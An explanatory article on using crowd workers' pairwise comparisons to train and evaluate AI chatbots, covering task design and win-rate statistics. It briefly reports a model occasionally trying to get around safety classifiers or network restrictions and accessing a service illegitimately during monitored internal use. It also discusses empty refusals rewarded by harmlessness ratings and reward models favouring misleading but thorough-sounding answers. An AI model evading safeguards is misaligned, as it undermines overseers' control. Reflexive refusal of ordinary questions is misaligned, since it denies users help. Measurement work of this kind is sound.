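# Crowd workers as judges of AI models: comparative rating and its place in safety testing

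## What crowd evaluation is and what it is used for

Crowd evaluation means paying people, usually through an outside platform, to judge the output of an AI model. Companies that build chatbots use it to shape how their models answer and to check how well a particular model answers. Much of the work is comparative rating, in which a person reads two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best one instead of scoring each one separately.

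In a simple task, the screen might show a question from someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants to know whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. Below it are two responses, A and B. Response A allows a normal dose of ibuprofen if the user takes it with food. Response B warns that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, names paracetamol as the usual alternative and suggests calling the pharmacist. The worker has to choose the safer response, picks B and perhaps types a sentence of explanation. One response may come from a new model and the other from its predecessor, but the labels don't show which is which.

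The developer can use several hundred such choices, across several hundred questions, to calculate a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's response. A tie usually counts as half a win for each model. A win rate of 50% means that raters have no overall preference. Because the win rate only compares the two models, a model could win most of its comparisons and still give dangerous advice, if the other model's advice is worse.

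### The workers and the companies in between

A crowd worker does short judgement tasks and is paid by the task or by the hour. The broader term "rater" also includes experts and volunteers. Some crowd workers find tasks on open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lists annotation, content moderation and attempts to provoke harmful output among the safety jobs that organisations now place on crowdsourcing platforms.

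Others come through firms that recruit more like an employment agency. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which supply AI companies with coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists. Applicants first have a video interview with an AI avatar, and Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told CBS News in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that it hires everyone from chess champions to wine hobbyists. Mercor also advertises for "generalists" to look for errors in AI search results. The warfarin question could go to either a generalist or a specialist. A generalist can see that response B is more cautious, but may need a pharmacist's knowledge to judge whether it is correct.

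The developer decides what it wants to know, generates the responses and writes guidelines that define what "safer" means. It then relies on a data vendor, a company that recruits, manages and usually pays these people. Sometimes a separate agency does the recruiting. Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes, from leaked documents, an OpenAI programme in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, the recruitment agency Crossing Hurdles finds people for this work and directs them to Mercor, which pays them.

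Job postings typically leave out the developer's name, CBS News found, and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders learn even less. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures about its Claude 4 models, Anthropic states that it gets human-generated data from its own teams and from "a variety of third party data generation vendors", none of which it names. Anthropic earned no point for disclosing the instructions it gives these vendors. Without such guidelines, it is hard to interpret a published win rate for safety, because the guidelines define what "safer" means.

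### One choice, two uses

When a worker chooses response B, the developer may add that choice to the preference data it uses to train a model, or count it towards a win rate that measures a model already trained. The worker's screen does not have to show which use the choice will have.

Training usually runs through a reward model. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and its job is to predict which responses people would prefer. For the warfarin question it gives one score to response A, $r_A$, and another to response B, $r_B$. In the standard set-up the difference between the scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers B:

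$$P(\text{B over A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model over many pairs until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The chatbot then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the chatbot towards responses that score well. The worker's judgement therefore affects the product indirectly, through a model that scores huge numbers of responses no person has read.

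A choice between two responses does not show whether either is acceptable, so some researchers collect that judgment separately. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) pairs a reward model for helpfulness with a "cost model" for harm. The cost model learns from both the comparison and a label marking each response as safe or unsafe, so two dangerous answers about warfarin would both count as unsafe.

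The reward model can also learn to favor misleading answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a reward model that Anthropic researchers trained on crowd workers' choices and tested on comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the better response 86% of the time, compared with a mean human score of 75% that another group had reported on the same set. But in three cases it chose the wrong response with high confidence, each time preferring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. Such an error matters more in training, where it rewards a chatbot for sounding thorough, than in an evaluation, where it distorts one figure that somebody can go back and check.

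Evaluation also needs far fewer judgements than training a reward model. A reward model has to predict preferences about prompts that none of the workers saw, on anything from tax law to self-harm, and it needs many comparisons to cover that range because each one provides only a little information about one pair of responses. A win rate is a single proportion, and its precision depends on the number of comparisons and hardly at all on how many different questions users might ask. If two models are evenly matched, 400 independent judgements on a random sample of prompts give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. That is enough to tell a clear improvement from no change, and another hundred thousand judgements would rarely alter the decision.

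"Small-scale" crowd evaluation means work of this second size, which uses hundreds to a few thousand judgements to answer one question about a model, such as whether the new version gives safer advice on medication than the old one. The 2022 Anthropic paper gives an example at the low end, using 320 comparisons to check how often its researchers, the crowd workers and the reward model agreed with one another. Collecting training data is a different kind of operation. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that thousands of contractors help improve OpenAI's models. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, one of the documents behind Cox's story indicates that some projects can involve more than 10,000.

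The two uses mix in practice. The preference-vector paper trained its reward and cost models to evaluate its finished systems, and it also had student volunteers rate responses without knowing which system had written them. The uses also mix, less obviously, when the same workers, following the same guidelines, supply the training data and then judge the result. The developer has by then optimised the model for those workers' tastes, so a high win rate from them is weaker evidence than the same win rate from workers who had no part in the training.

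### Automated judges, adversarial testing and system cards

Most comparisons of this kind are now made by automated judges, which are language models instructed to grade or compare other models' responses. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) reproduces one such instruction. The judge must weigh helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and level of detail, ignore the order and length of the two responses, and return one of five verdicts, from "A is clearly better" through a tie to "B is clearly better". A crowd worker could follow the same instruction almost word for word, so a small set of human choices can be used to check the judge.

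Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the attempt to make a model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the fault. The tester writes the prompts as well as reading the answers, and even a single harmful output counts as a finding. In Anthropic's *testing and mitigating elections related risks*, experts begin with questions that an ordinary voter might ask and work up to hostile ones, trying each prompt several times. Anthropic's partners then compare the outputs with the company's policies. This work produces a list of weaknesses rather than a win rate, though a developer can later give the same prompts to two models and have raters compare the answers.

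A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages and covers topics including cyberattack capabilities, harmful requests and the model's behaviour as an agent. A short passage near the front states that crowd workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It gives no numbers and does not specify whether the safety evaluation consists of comparisons. System cards also report changes in risk estimates. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

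### Where people can compare outputs in a safety pipeline

Developers test a model at several points between the first training run and everyday use, and the Opus 5 card describes the sequence at one company reasonably well. The company first pretrains the model on a large body of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant with a certain character and certain limits, using human comparisons as preference data.

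During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and tests those too. For the most serious risks, Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots of a model. It also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which gives an idea of what the model could do if its refusals failed. A small crowd evaluation works well for comparing snapshots. The developer can give two snapshots the same 500 sensitive prompts and ask raters which answers are safer. If they judge the later snapshot less safe, the developer still has time to change the training.

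When deciding whether to release a model, Anthropic bases its final judgement about catastrophic risks on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. Its listed evidence consists of automated evaluations, red teaming by outside experts, third-party assessments and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Crowd comparison is not on the list, and it is hard to see what it could contribute, because a generalist cannot tell which of two recipes for a chemical weapon would work.

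Comparative rating is more useful for ordinary sensitive conversations. Anthropic noted in the same card that Opus 5 performed about as well as its predecessor in long exchanges on harmful topics, but that its responses in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than is desirable. A pass-or-fail check on harmful content can easily miss this difference, but someone who reads the old and new answers side by side is likely to notice it. Developers' published documents contain little information about how often they ask people to make such comparisons before a release.

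Monitoring begins once people are using the model, sometimes first inside the company. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. A random sample of a thousand completions would contain, on average, fewer than 0.1 such cases, so finding them requires automated monitoring of all completions.

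People can still compare outputs at this stage for other purposes, as in Project Lily. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt and sums up in a sentence what the user wanted. Punto Informatico reported that the contractor then compares four responses, notes at least three points on which they meet or miss the expected behaviour, and scores each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). Four separate scores give more information than a simple choice, and they can yield up to six pairwise comparisons. The aims mostly concern manner. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* mentions less flattery of the user, fewer emojis and more restrained language.

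Cox found that the guidelines have contractors escalate tasks with "potential safety concerns". But the programme is separate from OpenAI's manual safety checks, and Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that the reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes. They pay extra attention to medical answers that lack sources. So if the warfarin question appeared in the dashboard, a reviewer would probably mark down an answer that cited no sources, while somebody else would have to check the drug interaction.

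## How a comparison task is designed and run

Before rating begins, the developer has to choose the questions, finalize the instructions and decide how much raters may know about where the answers came from, and each of these decisions can bias the result.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, used a fairly typical modern design to test whether people prefer an answer as ordinary chat text or as a small interactive web page that the model builds for each prompt. They produced both kinds of answer to 100 prompts and hired 428 people on Prolific at $16 an hour. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The raters were native English speakers in the United States who used chatbots regularly, had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 90%. They saw the outputs labelled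 "Example 1" and "Example 2", and for each of eight questions they could pick either one or a tie. The web pages, which Claude 3.7 built, won 84% of comparisons overall against chat text from the same model and lost 12%.

### Choosing the prompts

Chen and colleagues gave both systems the same fixed list of prompts, so neither could win by getting easier ones. Claude 3.7 wrote the prompts, which were spread evenly over ten subject areas. Half had fewer than 15 words, and half gave detailed goals and context.

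The mix of subjects strongly affects the overall result. Raters preferred the web pages 93.8% of the time in data analysis but only 50% in advanced machine learning, so a list with more machine-learning questions would have given a lower overall figure for the same two systems. Some prompts also favoured one side from the start, because someone who writes "I want to visualize my company's sales data" is practically asking for something other than a block of text. Chen and colleagues ran a further test in which real users supplied their own questions, and the results also favoured the web pages. A list of medication questions can likewise favour the model that gives more cautious answers, if the right answer to most of the questions is "see a doctor".

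The alternative is to let workers write the prompts, as Anthropic did for the 2022 data behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Workers could ask for help with any text-based task, and Anthropic sent suggestions to its regular workers over Slack. They could paste in a Wikipedia article and ask about it, ask a nonsensical question such as why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, or pretend that the model had explained the day before how to get away with robbing a bank.

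A fixed list of prompts covers only the risks its author thought of. Workers who write their own prompts can find others, but the test then depends on their habits. Anthropic discouraged repetition, and its researchers suspected that this pushed experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations. Two versions of a model tested a month apart would also get different prompts. A fixed list is probably better for comparing versions, and the developer can add the most revealing worker-written prompts to it over time.

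### One reply or a whole conversation

In the simplest task, the rater reads one prompt and two responses, chooses a response, and moves on. Anthropic's 2022 interface was a chat in which the worker typed a message and chose between two responses, either from the same model or from two different ones. The conversation then continued from the chosen response, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Anthropic collected roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness this way and 44,000 for harm.

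A chat can expose faults that a single reply can't, such as a model refusing a dangerous request at first but giving in when the user insists. But when two models compete in one chat, both continue from whichever response the worker preferred, so the test doesn't show what a bad answer would have led to. Suppose the old model tells the warfarin user that ibuprofen is fine. In real use, the user might next ask how many tablets to take, and the model might build on its mistake. In the test, the worker picks the other response and that exchange never happens. The developer could give each model its own conversation, but then the worker would no longer be comparing two responses to the same prompt.

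Anthropic was still using chats two years later. Its *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, from June 2024, describes how raters talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and earlier Claude models and evaluated them on a number of tasks, each with its own instructions. Experts preferred the new model to Claude 3 Opus in 82% of comparisons in law and 73% in both finance and philosophy. These figures describe progress within one company's models, and a lawyer's preference for an answer doesn't measure harm. Anthropic included human feedback evaluations again when it released its next two models that October, according to its *Model Card Addendum*.

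### Generating the responses and hiding their source

A language model usually gives a different response each time it receives the same prompt, because it picks each word partly at random. Generating several responses and keeping the best can make a weak model look strong. When Anthropic's researchers published sample responses in 2022, they generated 17 for each prompt and printed the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. Taking the first response every time is simpler in a comparison task.

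The models' settings also affect the comparison. The same researchers found smaller gaps between models in their crowd comparisons than in an earlier experiment. They thought this was mainly because they had switched off a setting that restricts a model to its more probable words, although the workers or their expectations may also have changed. A developer should therefore test each model with the settings its users will get.

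Next, the developer removes the names, so that a rater's opinion of a company can't affect the choice. Chen and colleagues put the text from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 in the same chat window without naming either model. Claude had also produced an "artifact", a separate panel for things like documents or code, in 26% of its answers, and the researchers deleted these, leaving only text. Raters could still see which output was a web page and which was a chat, and some may have guessed which one the researchers had built.

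Speed can also reveal which model is responding. Some of Anthropic's 2022 models generated up to about 16 responses and showed only the highest-scoring ones, which made them slower, and workers noticed. The developer can avoid this by generating all the responses in advance, though that rules out a live chat.

The last precaution is to randomise which response appears first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows what can otherwise go wrong. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, had annotators from the data vendor Scale AI compare pairs of responses. The annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. People may favour whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. The researchers could not tell which, because they were not sure the models had been spread evenly across the two positions.

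If the order had been chosen at random, the stronger models would have appeared first and second about equally often, and any remaining gap would have suggested an effect of position. That effect would also have helped and hurt every model equally. Without randomisation, a gap of this size could raise the win rate of a model whose responses always came second from 50% to between 52% and 53%, with ties counted as half a win, even if its responses were no better.

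### One question or several

The developer can ask which response is better overall, or ask about each quality separately. Chen and colleagues did both. Raters preferred the web pages to chat text from GPT-4o by 69% to 30% overall. The lead was largest on visual appeal, at 80% to 13%, but only 54% to 41% on how efficiently a user could get the task done. The overall figure alone would not reveal this difference.

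Raters sometimes give similar answers to different questions. When the chat text came from Claude 3.7, the web pages won all seven specific questions with 81% to 89%. The pages may have been better in every respect, or raters may have formed one overall impression and repeated it for each question.

For safety, the important distinction is between helpfulness and harm. Anthropic collected judgements of each in separate tasks in 2022, and found that a reward model trained on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the more helpful response was often the more harmful one. If a developer asks only which response is better, each rater has to decide how much risk a useful answer is worth. A win rate of 50% could then mean that nobody saw a difference, or that half the raters preferred caution and half preferred detail.

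### Instructions and the empty refusal

Anthropic's researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a variety of judgements would make up for the lack of strict rules. They also gave workers some worked examples. If a user asked about the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta, workers were to treat an exact figure of $317 as a terrible response, because the model had no access to prices. They were to prefer an honest guess of a few hundred dollars to a bare statement that the model couldn't search the internet. Workers often chose responses containing broken web links, even though Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful".

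In the adversarial task, workers tried to make the model behave badly and, at each turn, picked the *more* harmful response, which let them explore a weakness fully. In early versions, they had to provoke harmful behaviour but choose the least harmful response, which confused some workers and led them to make mistakes.

Because workers picked the worse response, the data taught the model what to avoid but contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. The researchers concluded that "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Many of their early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. In the published samples, the response to "Should I join ISIS?" was "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question," which is harmless but doesn't help a person who might be serious. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a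 hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. They advised others to have workers choose the better response instead.

*Constitutional AI*, also from 2022, describes an attempt to train a harmless but "non-evasive" assistant without human labels for harm. Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to those trained on the earlier human feedback.

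An evaluation can reward empty refusals in the same way. A third response to the warfarin question might read, "I can't give medical advice." This is clearly safer than response A, which allows ibuprofen, but harder to compare with response B, which warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol. Neither the refusal nor response B contains anything dangerous, and a rater told only to avoid harm may pick the refusal because it makes no claims that could be wrong. The developer could then raise the model's safety win rate just by making it refuse more often.

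The instructions therefore need an explicit rule for evasive answers. Under one version, raters would consider what the user is likely to do next, since someone who gets no answer may take the ibuprofen anyway. They would prefer a refusal to a useful answer only when the useful answer is dangerous, and would choose the more informative of two safe responses.

Wang and colleagues told their annotators to judge responses by four criteria, in strict order of priority: following the prompt's instructions, factual correctness, formatting and clarity. Under this order, a refusal ranks below almost any decent attempt, which was reasonable because their prompts contained no unsafe content. If a developer reused the guidelines for a request to plan a robbery, annotators following them would prefer the response with the better plan.

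### Recording the choice

The annotators in that project had seven options. Six ranged from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with three strengths of preference on each side, and the seventh was "Neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look for small differences. When the researchers averaged the answers, the preferences still cancelled out to zero in 22% of the samples, and they dropped those pairs from the training data.

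In an evaluation, "no difference" is often the correct answer, especially for two versions of the same model, and forcing annotators to choose adds noise. It can also add bias if they are given a rule for breaking ties. Wang and colleagues, for example, told annotators to prefer the shorter response when they saw no other difference. This sensibly discourages padding in training data, but in an evaluation it would favor the model that writes shorter responses.

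The "neither" option is for pairs in which both responses are useless. In one example from the guidelines, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two responses are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving. Wang and colleagues excluded "neither" votes from their data because a reward model learns little from a choice between two useless answers. In a safety evaluation, those votes may be the most important result, and the developer should report them separately from the win rate.

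Strength ratings need definitions, or annotators will use "slightly better" and "much better" inconsistently. Wang and colleagues reserved "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or formatting and for matters of taste. Annotators had to choose "much better" if one response was correct and the other wasn't. That rule would apply to the warfarin pair.

A reward model trained with the strength of workers' preferences scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score, while one trained without it scored 91.5. Anthropic made less use of preference strength in 2022. It told workers to click near the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or equally bad, and then discarded the weakest preferences. This tended to remove pairs in which both responses had serious problems, along with pairs in which both were fine.

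Some designs also ask workers to explain their choice. In one of Nvidia's examples, the user wants a list labelled with lower-case letters starting from D. The rater explained that the losing response used capitals and made false claims about respiration. Explanations like this show which rule the rater applied, so the developer can find out whether people are judging safety by tone or length. The explanations did little for training, since reward models that learned to write them scored 88.1 at best, against 90.0 for a similar model that learned only the choice. Anthropic tried to get the same information by letting some workers rewrite one of the responses and recording the edited version as better than the original.

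### Comparing responses or scoring them

The developer can also have raters score each response on its own instead of choosing between two. Wang and colleagues had annotators score each response in a pair on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then choose between the two. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison revealed differences that the scale did not.

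Scores and comparisons worked almost equally well as training data. The best reward model trained only on scores reached 93.0 on RewardBench, the best one trained only on comparisons reached 92.7, and a model that used both reached 93.7 before further tuning. These results are about training reward models and don't show which format measures a finished model better. The two sets of judgements also weren't independent, since annotators chose between responses they had just scored.

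Machine translation research provides more direct evidence about evaluation. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) kept absolute scores but varied the number of translations on the screen from one to four, depending on the condition. Professional translators read English texts with Japanese translations from nine AI systems and one human. They marked each error as minor or major and scored every translation from 0 to 100.

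| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters (points) | Gap when a rater repeats a judgement (points) | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing raters three translations at once reduced the time per segment by 31%, mainly because they read the source text once instead of three times. Different raters' scores also agreed more closely. But raters did not become more consistent with themselves, and they marked fewer errors, so part of the time saved may have come from less thorough checking.

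The scores also depended on how the translations were displayed. All ten translators, human and machine, got higher average scores when three translations appeared together than when each appeared alone, and the human translator rose from fifth place to third. A stronger rival on the same screen lowered a translation's score slightly, by about half a point on average. A developer that tracks scores from one release to the next should therefore keep the layout fixed.

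Better instructions made raters agree more closely even when they saw only one translation at a time. In a smaller trial, Zouhar and colleagues compared an older scoring method with their own version, which added clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a written description of what each range of scores meant. The average gap between raters fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, though each segment took about 16 seconds longer. Crowd workers without a translator's training might benefit more from this guidance, or they might ignore it.

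A safety evaluation can combine the two formats by having raters choose the safer response and then label each response safe or unsafe, as in the training data for the cost model described earlier. Labeling adds little work because the rater has already read both responses.

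## How choices become scores, and how many are needed

Suppose a developer gives a new model and its predecessor the same 200 questions about medication. A different rater judges each pair of responses and must pick a winner. The new model wins 116 times, so its win rate is 116/200, or 58%. Some of that lead could be luck, and the developer needs to know how much.

### The margin of error

Another 200 questions and another 200 raters would give a slightly different win rate. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a win rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ independent comparisons without ties, it is

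$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed win rate gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 65%. If the developer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true win rate, which is the rate the model would get with an unlimited supply of similar questions and raters. Because 50% lies just outside the interval, the new model is probably better, but the interval is too wide to show whether its advantage is small or large.

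This formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model won all 20 comparisons, the standard error would be zero, wrongly implying certainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which handles such cases better and would give 84% to 100%. For the medication example it gives 51.1% to 64.6%, so the choice of formula hardly matters there.

Comparative rating also gains some precision automatically. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises anyone testing two models on the same questions to analyse the difference question by question, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and the shared difficulty cancels out. A rater who compares two responses to one prompt judges that difference directly.

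### How many comparisons to collect

It is better to settle the number in advance. The usual convention asks for 80% power at the 5% level: if the new model really is better by a given amount, the evaluation should produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time, and if the models are equal, it should do so only 5% of the time. To tell a true win rate $p$ from 50%, the developer needs about

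$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons. That comes to 783 for a true win rate of 55% and 194 for 60%. Because the gap is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the work.

If the true win rate is 58%, 305 comparisons are needed. With 200, the developer had only about a 62% chance of getting the significant result it found. Finding no significant difference after 200 comparisons is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

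A small overall difference between two models can also come from a large difference on a few prompts. Suppose the new model gives better answers to 5% of the questions and equally good answers to the rest, and raters who must pick a winner choose at random when the answers are equally good. The true win rate is then 52.5%, and the developer would need about 3,100 comparisons to detect the difference. Allowing ties removes most of the noise from these random choices, and so does choosing more prompts of the kind where the models differ.

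### When the same people rate many pairs

All these figures assume independent comparisons, with a new rater each time. In practice, a platform might supply 20 people who judge ten pairs each. If one of them prefers cautious answers, that preference will affect all ten of their choices, so those choices carry less information than ten choices from ten different people.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

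$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of ratings per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With $m = 10$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 200 ratings are then worth about 105 independent ones, the standard error rises from 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, and the interval in the example widens to between 49% and 67%. It now includes 50%, so the developer can no longer rule out that the models are equally good.

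| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed | Needed with ten ratings per rater and ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 | 9,318 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,488 |
| 58% | 305 | 580 |
| 60% | 194 | 369 |
| 65% | 85 | 162 |

Hiring more raters helps more than giving the same raters more pairs to judge. With $\rho$ at 0.1, 20 raters can never provide more information than 200 independent ratings, however many pairs they judge.

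The same problem arises when several people judge the same pair of responses, since an unusually bad response will lose with all of them. Taking the majority of three votes, as Chen and colleagues did, leaves one result per prompt. A developer that keeps all three votes should treat them as a cluster. Miller gives a formula that estimates the correction from the data, without anyone having to guess $\rho$:

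$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \neq j}(s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the $i$-th result in cluster $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the overall average. The added term is large when results in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average. Miller applied this correction to automated tests of Anthropic models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the naive one, about what a ninth as many independent questions would give.

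The correction requires a record of who rated what, which public data don't always include. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. The published data contain no user identifiers, so the researchers could not test whether votes by the same person were related, and their intervals may be too narrow. A developer that pays its raters can record an identifier for each one.

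### From win rates to ratings

A win rate is enough to compare two models, but a developer comparing five snapshots needs a single scale for all of them, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952.

The model assigns each competitor a positive strength $\pi$ and assumes that its chance of winning equals its share of the two strengths:

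$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The odds of a win, meaning the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, are therefore $\pi_i/\pi_j$. Taking logarithms and writing $\beta$ for $\ln \pi$ gives

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j$$

so the log-odds of a win are the difference between two strengths. This is the formula that reward models use, applied to whole models instead of single responses.

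In the example, the odds are 116 to 84, or 1.38, and their natural logarithm is 0.32. Most leaderboards convert it to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174. This puts the new model 56 points ahead, and the interval of 51% to 65% becomes 8 to 106 points. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one.

Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged. Each leaderboard therefore sets its own reference point. Chatbot Arena, the best-known public site for such votes, gave one older Mixtral model a score of 1,114 and measured the others from there (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). Compar:IA's researchers set the average to 1,000, so a score of 1,150 on one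 site can't be compared with 1,150 on the other.

### Ranking models that never met

Suppose raters also preferred the predecessor to an older version in 120 of 200 comparisons, and nobody compared the new model with that older version directly. The Bradley–Terry model adds the log-odds from the two sets of comparisons, 0.32 + 0.41 = 0.73, which gives the new model an expected win rate of 67% over the older version. Both estimates have sampling error, so the 95% interval runs from 58% to 76%. With 200 direct comparisons, it would narrow to about 61% to 74%.

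When there are many models and many pairs were never compared, a computer finds the set of strengths that makes the observed votes most probable. This is a logistic regression in which each vote is coded +1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Unlike a plain win rate, these strengths account for the opponents each model faced. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (2024) points out that a model facing only strong opponents can have a lower win rate than a worse model facing weaker ones.

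Chatbot Arena originally updated its scores after every vote, as chess ratings are updated after every game. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they switched to fitting all the votes together because this gives better statistical estimates. Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because a player's strength changes over the years, but a fixed version of a chatbot should be equally good in every comparison.

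The comparisons must connect all the models, directly or through other models. If the developer compares two spring snapshots with each other and two autumn snapshots with each other, no calculation can show whether the autumn pair is better. Adding the same reference model to both sets of comparisons solves this. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors compared the results in blind votes. The agents received the votes on their own models and trained improved versions, which visitors judged in a second round. Nvidia's own chatbot version of the base model was included in both rounds, so the researchers could measure the gap between each agent's model and the same competitor before and after.

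The choice of pairs also affects the cost. Chiang and colleagues found that votes were most useful for pairs whose comparison was still uncertain, so their system showed those pairs more often and reweighted the votes to correct for the imbalance. A developer with a fixed budget can do the same by running a short first round and then using most of the remaining comparisons on models with similar scores.

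Even so, rankings are often less certain than they look. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a tournament between 11 coding agents, no two neighbours in the ranking differed significantly, and the leader's true rank could have been anywhere from first to fifth. To allow for this, Chiang and colleagues rank each model by counting only the models whose entire interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

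The uncertainty of a rank is harder to estimate than that of a score. One common method draws new samples from the existing data and recalculates the ranking each time. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tested this method in simulations. The intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied but only 66% of the time when some were. Snapshots of the same model can easily be tied. The paper proposes instead testing every pair of models and counting, for each model, how many others are significantly better or worse.

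Ten models make 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would look significantly different by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of pairs grows. The correction counts every pair, including those the user would not have reported.

Close rankings can also depend on a few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the votes with the most influence on Chatbot Arena's ranking and found that removing 0.003% of all votes could change the top model. Losing the same number of votes at random would not necessarily have this effect, but first place is still a poor summary when the top two scores are nearly equal.

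### Ties and circular preferences

Raters in the example could not call a tie. If they could, the result might have been 96 wins, 64 losses and 40 ties. Counting each tie as half a win still gives 58%. Dropping the ties leaves 96 wins out of 160, or 60%, and raises the lead from 56 Elo points to 70. Either rule is defensible as long as the developer states which one it used.

The rule for counting ties can also change a ranking. Suppose one model wins 60 comparisons against a reference model and loses 40, while another wins 40, loses 20 and ties 40. Both have a win rate of 60% if ties count as half-wins, but the second model leads by 67% to 60% if ties are left out.

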